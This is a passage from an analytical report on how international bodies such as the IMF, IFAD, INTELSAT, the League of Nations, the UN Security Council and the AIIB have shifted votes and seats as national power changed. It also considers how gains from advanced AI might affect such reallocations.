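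Saudi Arabia did not keep all of its gain. Its share of quotas reached 3.6 percent in the mid-1980s and is now about 2.1 percent. Its quota is SDR 9.99 billion, according to the IMF.

### A fund divided into thirds

Oil exporters had more influence in the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), the UN lender to poor farmers, because they helped found it. When it opened in 1977, rich countries, oil exporters and other developing countries each had 600 of its 1,800 votes and a third of the board seats.

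IFAD's *Voting Rights of Member States and Membership of the Executive Board* (2005) explains the reasoning behind the split of votes. Rich countries, oil exporters and other developing countries each held a third. The donors, who were the rich countries and the oil exporters, had a two-thirds majority, as did the oil exporters and other developing countries combined. The oil exporters' votes would therefore decide any dispute between donors and borrowers. In practice the board took all its decisions by consensus.

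The rich countries divided 17.5 percent of their votes equally and the rest by contributions. The exporters divided 25 percent equally and the rest by contributions, and the other developing countries divided all of theirs equally.

IFAD's later calculations imply that, up to the third replenishment (a round of new contributions), the exporters had pledged about 37 percent of the money and paid about a third of what the fund received. Their share of the votes roughly matched their share of the money, while the rich countries paid about three-fifths of the money and held a third of the votes. In 1976 African ministers thanked the exporters for their contribution and criticised the conditions that rich countries had placed on theirs, according to AfricanLII's *Resolution on the International Fund for Agricultural Development*.

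The equal thirds lasted until 1997, when members replaced them with a rule that links votes to contributions. The rich countries had wanted such a link, and the United States had threatened to withdraw its money. Each $158 million of new contributions now creates 100 votes. Some are membership votes, which every country receives equally, and the rest go to contributors. The rule still protects poorer members by guaranteeing developing countries outside the exporters' group one-third of new votes as membership votes.

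The exporters contributed much less in later rounds and received under 8 percent of the new votes. By 2005 they had 17.1 percent of all votes, about half of their original share, while the rich countries had 45 percent. IFAD's members were able to reduce the voice of a group that cut its contributions, which has been much harder at the IMF and the World Bank.

### INTELSAT, where votes followed use

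The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (INTELSAT), founded in 1964, built and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. At first its members were mostly Western countries, and the Soviet Union stayed out. The United States had the technology to build a system alone, but Forethought suggests that it gave up some control in exchange for the good publicity of an international project. The United States also needed foreign partners, because a satellite could carry a call from New York to Paris only if the French telephone authority connected it at the other end.

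The United States gave up little at first. Members' shares depended on their international and long-distance domestic telephone traffic, which gave the United States about 61 percent at the start. New members could take no more than 17 percent in total, so the American share could not fall below 50.5 percent. A US company, Comsat, managed the system.

These terms were temporary. INTELSAT (1971), the permanent treaty, took effect in 1973 and changed both the measure and the limits.

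| | Interim rules, 1964–1973 | Permanent rules, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of each member's share | Telephone traffic | Use of INTELSAT's satellites |
| Limit on the US share of votes | At least 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Votes needed for a major decision without unanimity | The United States plus 12.5% | Two-thirds of votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |

Under the permanent rules, a member that accounted for 5 percent of the satellites' use had to provide 5 percent of the capital and had about 5 percent of the votes on the Board of Governors. Some kinds of domestic use counted toward investment but not votes. Members recalculated the shares as use changed, and the new shares took effect at an annual meeting, without anyone having to negotiate a reform or wait for a parliament to ratify it.

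No governor could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much its country used the system. The other governors divided any excess equally. If one governor was due 52 percent and there were 20 others, each would gain 0.6 percentage points, which would matter much more to a governor with 2 percent than to one with 10.

A governor with 40 percent of the votes could still stop the others from reaching two-thirds. But if all the governors except three agreed, they could act however many votes those three had. The United States therefore kept a strong blocking position without an absolute veto. A separate assembly gave every state one vote on general policy and amendments.

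As other countries used the satellites more, the American share kept falling, from a majority in the 1970s to roughly a quarter in the 1980s and about a fifth in the 1990s.

The rule was acceptable partly because a state that wanted more votes had to use the system more and invest more, so it gained nothing by exaggerating its importance. Use was also easy to check, since INTELSAT sold the capacity. The IMF has no equivalent measure because its members disagree about what quotas should reflect.

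INTELSAT also let a government name a telecommunications company, public or private, to invest and vote in its place. The United States named Comsat, a private company, which then cast the largest block of votes in an intergovernmental body. Comsat could vote only because its government had chosen it.

### Seats for the most capable states

Some charters reserve seats for states that lead in a particular field. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, has a board of 35 states, of which 13 hold seats because of their atomic technology and 22 are elected. Its statute reserves ten seats for the members most advanced in that technology, and one for the most advanced member in each region the ten leave out.

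The outgoing board chooses these states every year, so the list could change quickly, but it has changed little, and partly for political reasons. In 1977 the board replaced South Africa, then under apartheid, with Egypt, although South Africa's nuclear industry was more advanced. When China joined in 1984, members created a tenth place for it so that no existing holder would have to leave. Germany still had a reserved place after it closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while South Korea, which builds reactors for export, had to seek election. Members agreed in 1999 to enlarge the board, but 25 years later too few had ratified the change.

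The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, reserves ten government seats on its governing body for states "of chief industrial importance," a phrase that dates from 1919. India was left off the first list and protested to the League of Nations, whose Council added it in 1922. In 1986 members voted to abolish the reserved seats, but the change needs ratification by two-thirds of all members, including five of the ten states that hold those seats. It had still not taken effect in 2025.

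All members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets rules for air travel, elect its council every three years. The treaty requires the council to adequately represent the states of chief importance in air transport. China moved into this group in 2004 as its airlines grew. Russia lost its place in 2022, after it invaded Ukraine, because too few states voted for it.

All three charters use terms that could follow a shift in power, such as "most advanced" or "chief importance," but none defines how to measure it, so the result depends on who decides. At the IAEA, the current seat holders choose their successors, and they have preferred adding a seat to removing one. At ICAO, states without reserved seats also vote, and they have removed a major aviation power, though for its conduct rather than a loss of capability.

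### Which of these conditions AI would meet

Newcomers gained voice fastest when an institution urgently needed something that only they could supply. Saudi Arabia had money to lend when the IMF was short of it and had few other lenders. A state that grew rich through AI could be in the same position if it ran a large surplus during a financial crisis. Without such a crisis, wealth would not be enough. China is willing to contribute more, but the IMF's members did not increase its share when they raised quotas in 2023.

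A lead in AI itself is harder to exchange for votes. The IMF lends currency, so it has no pressing need for a member's chips. A body that tested AI systems or shared access to them would need compute, and a state that supplied it could ask for votes in return. If the United States gained the most from AI, it would have less reason to make that trade, since it already has a veto in the main institutions.

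The established powers also agreed more easily when they kept something they valued. The United States kept its veto at the IMF, and it had a guaranteed majority for INTELSAT's first nine years. Members could make similar bargains over AI, but each safeguard may limit later reforms, as the IMF's 85 percent threshold has done.

Automatic rules avoid these negotiations, and INTELSAT's annual adjustment could keep pace with a lead that built up over two or three years. But members must first agree on the rule. Several proposals would copy INTELSAT for AI. Compute is an appealing measure because people can count chips, but it is less clear-cut than satellite use because the result depends on whether they are counted by location, owner or user.

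INTELSAT's rule moved votes away from the leader because other countries were catching up. If AI capability became more concentrated, the same rule would move votes toward the leader until the leader reached the cap, and smaller members would have much less reason to sign.

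## What happened in the League of Nations and the Security Council, where seats are hard to move?

An institution's members can adjust voting shares by a fraction of a percentage point, but a state either has a permanent seat or it doesn't. The founders of the League of Nations and its successor, the UN, gave permanent seats to the states they regarded as great powers. The League's members could add permanent seats fairly easily, but the League lost most of its influence within two decades. The UN Security Council has lasted more than eighty years without adding a permanent seat.

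### Germany's seat and Brazil's departure

The League opened in 1920 with an Assembly, where each member had one vote, and a smaller Council that dealt with most disputes. Britain, France, Italy and Japan sat on the Council permanently, and the Assembly elected four other members at first and six from 1922. Creating another permanent seat required the unanimous agreement of the Council and the approval of a majority of the Assembly, but not ratification by national parliaments.

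The victors of the First World War had kept Germany out of the League. In the Locarno treaties of 1925, Germany accepted its western borders, but the treaties would take effect only when it joined the League. Germany asked for a permanent seat on the Council, and the great powers agreed because they wanted the settlement. Poland, Spain and Brazil then asked for permanent seats. Brazil was an elected member of the Council, so it could block Germany's seat on its own. Negotiations failed on March 17, 1926, because members disagreed about how to share out the seats, according to Weimarer Republik e.V.'s chronology *The Weimar Republic*.

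Brazil complained that the permanent seats represented other continents but not the Americas. Its official note also objected to European influence and "the domination of the great Powers," according to a news cable in *League of Nations* (Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive). The British foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, told Parliament that Brazil was leaving because nobody had assured it of a permanent seat (Hansard, 1926).

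Robert Cecil, a British founder of the League, proposed a compromise in which the Assembly would elect nine Council members instead of six and could re-elect a state by a two-thirds majority, so that a country such as Brazil might stay on the Council indefinitely. Brazil and Spain both refused these "semi-permanent" seats. In June 1926 they left the Council, and Brazil gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the League, as The Spectator (1926) reported. Their departure removed the obstacle to Germany's entry, and Germany joined in September with a permanent seat. Spain later changed its mind, but Brazil confirmed its exit in 1928 and never rejoined.

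The League accommodated Germany in less than a year. The great powers accepted Brazil's exit because the Locarno settlement depended on Germany's entry and losing Brazil did them little harm. The case shows why seats are harder to bargain over than votes. At the IMF, Brazil could have settled for an extra half a percent of the votes, whereas each new permanent seat on the Council gave the states that had narrowly missed out a reason to ask for one.

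### Would more voice have kept Japan, Germany and Italy?

Japan, Germany and Italy held permanent seats when they decided to leave the League in the 1930s. In September 1931 the Japanese army began to seize Manchuria, in northeastern China. The Council voted 13 to 1 that Japan should withdraw its troops by mid-November, but decisions had to be unanimous, so Japan's vote blocked the resolution. China then took the dispute to the Assembly under a rule that excluded the parties' votes. In February 1933 the Assembly voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report rejecting Japan's claims. The Japanese delegation walked out, and a month later Japan gave notice that it would leave the League.

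Germany's quarrel was over weapons, because the peace treaty of 1919 had limited its army to 100,000 men. In December 1932 the other powers accepted in principle that Germany should have equal rights in armaments, but they wanted to phase them in over several years. Hitler, who took power the next month, used the delay as his reason for leaving the League in October 1933, when he was already rearming in secret.

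Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. League members restricted trade with Italy but kept selling it oil, and in December the British and French foreign ministers secretly agreed on a plan to offer Italy much of Ethiopia. Members lifted these trade sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had won, and Italy left the League in December 1937.

More seats or votes would not have met these demands. Japan could already block Council decisions, so the only further power that might have kept it in the League was a veto over any judgment of its own conduct. With that veto, Japan might have stayed, but the League could no longer have judged Japan's conduct, as China was relying on it to do.

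A better argument is that earlier slights weakened the League's supporters in Japan. In 1919 Japan proposed that the League's founding treaty endorse the equality of nations, a clause aimed at racial discrimination. The clause won 11 of 17 votes, but the chairman, US President Woodrow Wilson, ruled that it needed unanimity. Japanese nationalists could cite this for years. Still, Japan stayed in the League for 13 years after its founding and left only after the Japanese army had begun making foreign policy by conquest. More respect might have helped the army's opponents at home, but it seems unlikely to have satisfied the army.

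Governments were soon making the main decisions outside the League. In September 1938, while the League's Assembly was meeting in Geneva, Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed at Munich to transfer part of Czechoslovakia to Germany. The League had no formal replacement until 1945, so this is a clear case of governments bypassing an institution rather than replacing it.

### The Washington Naval Treaty, a division by capability

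The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 divided naval power directly, without a council or votes. It limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that governments then regarded as the measure of a navy. The limits in the table come from the official British text, held in the archive of Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO (1924).

| Country | Limit (tons) | Share of total | Ratio |
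|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 30.6% | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 30.6% | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 18.4% | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 10.2% | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10.2% | 1.67 |

Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage rather than 60. Its naval planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific needed to be at least 1.5 times as strong as the defender. At 70 percent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, below that threshold, while at 60 percent it would be 1.67 times as strong. Japan accepted 60 percent in return for a ban on new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong, which left the American fleet without a strong base near Japan.

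Japan got a good deal if the alternative was an arms race. The American economy was roughly six times the size of Japan's, and the United States already had a large naval building program under way. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the ratio largely because he thought Japan could not win an arms race.

The treaty did not provide for inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it authorised, began and finished a new capital ship, and report the ship's size. Other governments could check much of this through naval attachés and the press, because a battleship was about 200 metres long and took years to build in a dockyard. A ship's weight was harder to check than the number of ships. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each, and Japan and Italy built several well over the limit, but the other powers did not establish this at the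 time.

Opposition still grew in Japan. Many naval officers saw the ratio as a public mark of inferiority and never gave up the 70 percent target. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and the government accepted it over the naval staff's objections. A nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, that November, and he died of his wounds the next year. By 1934 the treaties' opponents controlled the navy, and Japan demanded the same upper limit as the United States and Britain, but both refused.

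The Washington Naval Treaty could not end before December 31, 1936, and a government that wanted to end it then had to give two years' notice, according to the text at the National Library of New Zealand. Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, and the treaty's limits on warships lapsed on the first possible date. Japan then built the largest battleships in history. But in 1940 the US Congress authorised expanding the American navy by about 70 percent, which Japan could not match.

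Japan's share of tonnage was well above its share of economic strength, so a gap between capability and allocation cannot explain why it left. Its leaders compared their limit with the American one. A future agreement that divided compute by current capability could meet the same objection, even from a state it treated generously. Compute would also be harder to verify than battleship tonnage, because chips can be smuggled. *Factors Affecting Arms Control, 1919-39* calls drawing conclusions from the period's agreements "a hazardous undertaking," and one treaty among five naval powers is thin evidence about a very different technology.

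### How members can change the Security Council

The UN Charter sets the number of Security Council seats and names the permanent members, so changing either requires a formal amendment. Article 108 sets out a two-step procedure for amendments.

1. Two-thirds of all the members of the General Assembly must vote for the amendment. With 193 members, that means 129 votes. Abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against, and nobody has a veto.
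2. Two-thirds of all members must then ratify the amendment through their own constitutional procedures, and all five permanent members must be among them. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent.

An amendment that passes both steps binds every member, including those that opposed it. It could take effect against the wishes of 64 countries, but not without France's ratification, even if 188 other countries ratified it. The Charter sets no deadline for ratification, so a permanent member can block an amendment by never ratifying it.

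UN members have enlarged the Security Council once, from 11 seats (five permanent and six elected) to 15. By 1963 decolonisation had raised the UN's membership from 51 to 113, and the new African and Asian states wanted more seats. On December 17, 1963, the General Assembly voted 97 to 11, with four abstentions, to add four elected seats. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. The only permanent member in favor was China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held. Yet all five ratified the amendment within about twenty months, and it took effect on August 31, 1965. Both sides in the Cold War were seeking the new states' support, and governments that had opposed the amendment did not want to be the one that denied them seats.

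The permanent members gave up very little. The Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be "second-class"* (2026) reports that India's ambassador to the UN, Harish Parvathaneni, argues that the enlargement increased their relative power because it changed the ratio of permanent to elected members from 5:6 to 5:10. We can check this with the Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power. A member's score is the share of all possible orderings of the members in which that member's vote completes a winning coalition.

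On the present Council, an elected member is decisive only if all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members come before it in the voting order. That happens in 84 × 8! × 6! of the 15! possible orders, or 0.19 percent.

| | 11 members, 7 votes needed | 15 members, 9 votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Each permanent member | 19.7% | 19.6% |
| Each elected member | 0.22% | 0.19% |
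| All elected members together | 1.3% | 1.9% |

Harish is right in the sense that a permanent member had 91 times the voting power of an elected member before the enlargement and 105 times afterward. But the elected members as a group gained slightly. The index understates the elected members' power because it counts every abstention as a vote against, whereas a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution. Correcting this would leave the general picture similar, because the veto has the largest effect on the result.

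### How China's seat changed hands

The largest shift of power on the Council required no Charter amendment. After the Communists won China's civil war in 1949, the defeated government moved to Taiwan and kept China's permanent seat. By 1971, the People's Republic governed more than 800 million people, and Taiwan about 15 million. On October 25, 1971, the General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative. The Charter still names the "Republic of China" as a permanent member because the vote settled only who represented China.

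Russia took over the Soviet Union's Security Council seat in December 1991. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, told the UN in a letter that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, and no member objected.

China's seat passed quickly to the Beijing government in 1971 once it had enough votes, but this was 22 years after the civil war ended. For most of that time the United States organised the opposition, and its position weakened when President Richard Nixon began seeking better relations with Beijing. India, Japan, Brazil and Germany cannot use this route because none of them has a permanent seat.

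### The failed bid of 2005 and the talks in 2026

In 2005 those four countries, known as the G4, circulated a draft resolution to enlarge the Council to 25 members. It would have added six permanent seats, including two for Africa, and four elected ones. The new permanent members would not have used a veto until a review 15 years later. The African Union's own draft would have given them the veto immediately. A third group, now called Uniting for Consensus and led by Italy, wanted to add only elected seats. Its members included Pakistan, which opposes a permanent seat for India.

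The G4 needed African support. The UN then had 191 members, so the first step required 128 votes, and without the 53 African states the G4 would have had to win 128 of the remaining 138. In August, African leaders refused to merge their draft with the G4's, and none of the drafts came to a vote. Even if the G4 had won in the Assembly, the second step would have remained. China strongly opposed a seat for Japan, and the United States opposed the G4's draft.

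Governments have negotiated regularly over Council reform since 2009, and in July 2026 the General Assembly carried the talks over to another session. Japan, speaking for the G4, said that 119 members had explicitly supported adding both permanent and elected seats (United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2026). That is a majority, but ten short of the 129 votes an amendment needs, and the 119 disagree about who should get the seats and whether to include a veto. African states still want at least two permanent seats, with a veto if the veto is kept, and five elected seats.

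Negotiators have no common text to work from. According to IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026), the Uniting for Consensus group uses procedure to block one until there is consensus, but without a text members have little to build a consensus on. Pakistan answers that members must first narrow their differences, since a reform without wide support would not last. China also opposes starting text-based talks before there is a clear consensus, according to the Global Times' *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries* (2026).

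Consensus is a stricter standard than the Charter requires. Its defenders can reply that permanent members would refuse to ratify a reform they had opposed, but the events of 1963–1965 are evidence against this, at least for elected seats. New permanent seats threaten the existing permanent members more. In September 2026 Annalena Baerbock, then president of the Assembly, conceded that their agreement was "not really realistic" (Louis, 2026, *UNGA President sees some progress towards UNSC reform*). In late October a Russian diplomat said there was still no model that most members would support, according to RIA Novosti's *Согласованной модели реформы Совбеза ООН пока нет, заявили в ООН* (2026).

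The talks' co-chairs have proposed a compromise that resembles Cecil's of 1926. *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation* (AlBanai, 2026) describes six or seven "fixed regional seats." The Assembly would elect states to these seats for long terms, with up to two re-elections. While they served, these states would have the same powers as the permanent members, including the veto. India objects that a seat subject to election is not permanent, much as Brazil did a century ago. Pakistan dislikes that a state might hold such a seat forever.

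The proposal would also raise the number of states with a veto from five to as many as 12. If each holder had an independent 5 percent chance of vetoing a given resolution, 77 percent of resolutions would escape a veto with five holders (0.95 to the power of 5) and 54 percent with 12. Vetoes aren't independent, since allies often object to the same resolutions, so the actual drop would probably be smaller. The proposal would still make the Council more representative but less able to act.

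### Why the Council outlived its representation gap

Some of the gaps between national power and permanent seats are decades old. Lipscy notes that Japan has outranked Britain and France on a widely used index of national capabilities since roughly the 1970s, and has been about level with Russia since the Soviet Union collapsed. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20 percent of the UN's regular budget, while China paid 3.2 percent and Russia 1.6. Japanese diplomats told Lipscy that lacking a permanent seat had deprived them of access to private discussions and influence over resolutions on North Korea.

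The veto gives the permanent members little reason to leave. The League Assembly condemned Japan in 1933 without counting Japan's vote, whereas a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any sanctions or use of force against itself. Russia's representative said in 2025 that without the veto the UN "would have met the same regrettable fate as the League of Nations," according to the United Nations' *True Security Council Reform Crucial to Regaining Public Trust* (2025). Russia benefits from this argument, but the exits of Japan, Germany and Italy from the League support it. The veto also prevents the Council from acting against the states most capable of starting a large war.

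As Lipscy's theory of outside options would predict, states without a permanent seat stay in the UN because no other body can make decisions on peace and security that bind almost every state. Those that want a permanent seat also get some of what they want by winning elected seats, which Japan has done 12 times and India eight. Indonesia is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the UN. It did so in January 1965, after its enemy Malaysia took an elected seat on the Council, and returned the next year having gained nothing.

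### Have states bypassed the Council?

States have often used force without the Council's permission. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and vetoes blocked resolutions to end the war that followed, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). China and Russia later vetoed a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran.

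These cases are weaker evidence of bypass than they seem, because the Council has never controlled its permanent members' wars. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed resolutions on their attack on Egypt, and the Soviet Union vetoed one on its invasion of Hungary.

The number of resolutions is a better guide, though a rough one. The Council adopted about 15 a year from 1946 to 1989, about 62 a year from 1990 to 2019, and 46 in 2024. It is less active than in the three decades after the Cold War, but still much more active than during it. Powerful states still seek its approval when they can get it. In November 2025 the United States obtained a resolution endorsing its plan for Gaza and authorising an international force there, with Russia and China abstaining.

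Adding seats to the Security Council would do little about the vetoes. In September 2025, a resolution on the war in Gaza won 14 of the 15 votes but failed because the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Summary of the 15th plenary meeting of the General Assembly* (2025). Adding members could not have changed that result. Since 2022, the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate it. This makes a veto politically harder to use, but the Assembly cannot override it.

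Advanced AI would probably affect the Council differently from the IMF, because the two states with the most compute, the United States and China, already have permanent seats and vetoes. A lead for either would not create a new claim to a seat. The mismatch between power and seats would grow among the other permanent members, since Britain, France and Russia could fall far behind and still block any amendment that removed them. A state such as India that rose quickly through AI would still need 129 votes in the General Assembly and the consent of all five permanent members to gain a permanent seat.

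## When do dissatisfied states build rival institutions, and what do they gain?

India and Japan cannot set up a second Security Council, because no other body's decisions bind almost every state. But any group of governments with enough money can set up a bank and lend to others. Since the 1990s, China, Japan and their partners have founded several lenders that do similar work to the World Bank and the IMF.

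### Moving an issue or creating a competitor

In *Contested multilateralism* (2014), Julia Morse and Robert Keohane examine what happens when a dissatisfied coalition uses one international institution to challenge another. They use "contested multilateralism" only when the two institutions' rules or practices conflict. The term excludes a dispute between the General Assembly and the Security Council, because both belong to the UN.

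A coalition can take an issue to another existing body, a tactic Morse and Keohane call regime shifting. In the 1980s American companies wanted stronger patent protection abroad. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents, gave each country one vote, and developing countries were pushing for weaker standards. Rich countries therefore took the issue to the trade negotiations that created the WTO. The agreement they obtained in 1994 set minimum standards, and a country that refused them would have lost the tariff cuts negotiated at the same time.

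Courts can challenge an institution too. In 2001 Yassin Kadi, a Saudi national whom the Security Council had listed as a supporter of terrorism, sued in a European court to stop the EU from freezing his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice ruled that he had been denied a defense and struck down the EU's regulation. The Council then appointed an ombudsperson to review such listings. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has stood unless the Council's committee agrees by consensus to overrule it. Sweden had complained about the listings in 2002 but got little change because it had no outside body to turn to.

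If no existing body suits the coalition, it can found one and write the voting rules itself. Morse and Keohane call this competitive regime creation. They expect the older institution to adapt when its critics have a good alternative, so if the critics found a competitor, bargaining has probably failed. The older institution's defenders may not have believed the threat, like the incumbents in the earlier example who underestimated R's outside option. Or they may have believed it, but a state with a veto thought it would lose too much by giving way.

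### Japan's Asian Monetary Fund and the Chiang Mai pool

Thailand's currency collapsed in July 1997. At a meeting in Tokyo, Japan, China, Australia and several other countries pledged money for its rescue, while the United States attended and pledged nothing. This encouraged Japanese officials to propose a permanent Asian Monetary Fund, reportedly with $100 billion, according to Amyx (2005), in *What Motivates Regional Financial Cooperation in East Asia Today?*

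The United States and the IMF opposed the idea, partly because they feared that easier loans would undermine the IMF's conditions. Eisuke Sakakibara, the Japanese official who proposed the fund, told Asia Times (2017) about an angry phone call from his friend Larry Summers, then a senior US Treasury official.

Japan also failed to win over China. Its officials first approached Beijing through Hong Kong's monetary authority, only months after Hong Kong had returned to Chinese rule. Amyx calls this approach a grave diplomatic error. China was negotiating to join the WTO and had to consider American reactions. It asked Japan to wait while its ministries decided, but Sakakibara thought there was no time. The proposal failed, and Asian governments settled for a looser cooperation agreement in Manila.

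Japan did gain at the IMF soon afterward, when governors approved a quota increase in January 1998 that put it ahead of Germany. But members had been negotiating that increase since before the crisis, so it is weak evidence that the threat of a rival fund won Japan any votes.

In May 2000 ten Southeast Asian countries, China, Japan and South Korea agreed at Chiang Mai, in Thailand, to build a network of currency swaps. A government short of dollars could exchange its own currency for some of another's reserves. China now supported regional cooperation because it wanted to calm its neighbors' worries about its growth. In 2010 the members merged the swaps into one pool, now worth $240 billion, with the votes set out in AMRO's *Members and Voting Power* (2025). (AMRO is the research office that monitors the members' economies.)

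| Contributor | Pledge ($ billion) | Votes from pledge | Basic votes | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, with Hong Kong | 76.8 | 76.8 | 3.2 | 28.4% |
| Japan | 76.8 | 76.8 | 3.2 | 28.4% |
| Ten Southeast Asian countries | 48.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 | 28.4% |
| South Korea | 38.4 | 38.4 | 3.2 | 14.8% |

China, Japan and the Southeast Asian group each have 80 votes. A loan needs two-thirds of all votes, so none of the three can block one alone, but any two can. Equal votes for China and Japan were reasonable in 2010, when their economies were about the same size. China's economy is now more than four times as large as Japan's at market exchange rates, so the regional pool underrepresents China too.

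The pool also remains tied to the IMF. Thailand has pledged $9.1 billion and can borrow up to 2.5 times that, or $22.8 billion, but only 40 percent of this larger sum, again $9.1 billion, is available without an IMF program. Its 1997 rescue was about $17 billion, so Thailand would still have to go to the IMF in a crisis of that size. The share available without an IMF program has risen from 10 percent in Amyx's account of 2005 to 30 percent in 2014 and 40 percent in 2020, according to AMRO's *Empowering Financial Security* (2025).

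Lenders had good reason to keep the IMF link. When members negotiated the first swaps, only Japan and China could be sure they would never need to borrow. As the likely lenders, they bore the risk of default, and the region had no independent body to judge a borrower's policies, so IMF conditions protected their money. Even China, which was not known for defending American influence, opposed loosening the link in 2005. *East Asian Financial Regionalism in Support of the Global Financial Architecture?* (2016) accordingly treats the Chiang Mai arrangement as nested within the global system.

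AMRO (2026) acknowledges that no member has ever borrowed from the pool, even during the pandemic. It attributes this partly to the region's resilience and partly to other sources of help. South Korea, for example, turned to a $30 billion swap line from the US Federal Reserve in 2008. Members have also only pledged their contributions to the pool, and each central bank keeps its own reserves until another member asks for them. In May 2026 ministers endorsed a roadmap toward paid-in capital, with a flexible timeline, according to AsianBondsOnline (2026).

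Japan's proposal led to an arrangement that supplements the IMF but has yet to lend anything. So far, it has mainly led the region's finance ministries to consult one another regularly, which they rarely did before 1997.

### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013, while the 2010 IMF reform was still waiting for approval from the US Congress. The United States publicly opposed the bank and pressed other countries to stay out, but 57 became founding members, as Qian, Vreeland and Zhao recount in *In-Group Punishment in International Relations*. Britain announced in March 2015 that it would join, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days.

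The political scientist Jason Kirk sees the allies' defiance as a sign of diminished American influence. China had made joining easier by hiring former staff of the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank and promising to follow those lenders' best practices. The allies also gave up little by joining, because they kept their votes in the Washington-based institutions. The United States and Japan stayed out.

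Founders agreed to subscribe $98.2 billion of the AIIB's $100 billion capital, and China took up about $29.8 billion of that, or 30.3 percent. China's share of the votes was smaller, at 26.06 percent, because members divide 12 percent of all votes equally and each founder received 600 extra votes. Under these rules, a founder with almost no capital had about 0.26 percent. Natalie Lichtenstein, the bank's first general counsel, notes that shareholding counts for less there than at many other development banks.

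China still has enough votes for a veto at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Changing the bank's charter, increasing its capital or choosing a president requires three-quarters of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the members. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, points out that China holds slightly more than it needs to block such decisions. China now has 26.4 percent of the votes. To push it below 25 percent without reducing its holding, the other members would have to increase the total number of votes by more than 5 percent, and they cannot raise the bank's capital without China's consent. China had objected to the United States having a similar veto at the IMF.

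Ordinary AIIB loans need only a simple majority, so China cannot approve or block one alone. The charter reserves at least 75 percent of the votes for regional members, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB)*. But China's influence may exceed its voting share. The AIIB's Canadian communications director resigned in 2023, alleging that the Chinese Communist Party dominated the bank, and Canada has suspended its participation indefinitely.

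By January 2026 the AIIB had 111 approved members and had approved $70 billion for more than 360 projects (AIIB, 2026). Over 130 of those projects were joint ventures with other development banks, including 56 with the World Bank (worth $13.6 billion) and 67 with the Asian Development Bank, which Japan and the United States lead. In 2023 the AIIB also agreed to guarantee some of the World Bank's loans to governments, which let the World Bank lend more (Devex, *AIIB turns 10*).

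The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) approved $10.6 billion in 2025 (AIIB, *2025 Impact Report*, 2026), compared with roughly $80 billion a year from the World Bank's two main lending arms. It has therefore supplemented the older lenders, and China has gained a bank of its own, in which it holds a veto and both its allies and its rivals hold shares.

### Did the new bank push Congress to approve the IMF reform?

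Some observers credit the AIIB with ending the delay in Congress's approval of the IMF's 2010 reform. The timing gives this some support, since Congress approved the reform just before the bank opened.

| Date | The AIIB | The IMF reform |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | Xi proposes the bank | Awaiting Congress |
| January 2014 | Talks with Asian governments begin | Congress leaves the reform out of a spending bill |
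| March 2014 | Talks continue | Senate leaders drop it from an aid bill for Ukraine |
| March 2015 | Britain, Germany, France and Italy say they will join | The US Treasury Secretary warns Congress that delay threatens American influence |
| June 2015 | 50 countries sign the charter | Still awaiting Congress |
| December 2015 | The charter takes effect (December 25) | Congress approves the reform (December 18) |
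| January 2016 | The bank opens (January 16) | The reform takes effect (January 26) |

Congress refused the reform twice before American allies joined the bank, then approved it nine months after they did. Treasury Secretary Jack Lew gave his warning in the same week as the European announcements. During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, the US government also promised him that it would put the reform into effect as soon as possible.

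But the administration already supported the reform. The doubters in Congress won a concession on one of their main complaints, the IMF's large loans to Greece. The bill required the IMF to drop the exception that had allowed such large loans to a country whose debts might be unsustainable, and the IMF did so in January 2016. The reform was also part of a $1.1 trillion spending bill, so no member of Congress had to vote on it separately.

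The AIIB was also a poor substitute for the IMF, because it finances infrastructure and does not rescue governments from currency crises. It probably gave the administration a better argument and made the delay more embarrassing, but there is much less reason to think it decided the outcome. There is better evidence for the reverse link, that China's discontent over its votes contributed to the founding of the bank.

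It is just as hard to show that the AIIB led to a concession at the World Bank. China gained votes there in 2018, two years after the AIIB opened, but World Bank members had promised regular reviews before the AIIB existed. They have not agreed to another reallocation since, though the AIIB has kept growing.

### Did borrowers move to the new lender?

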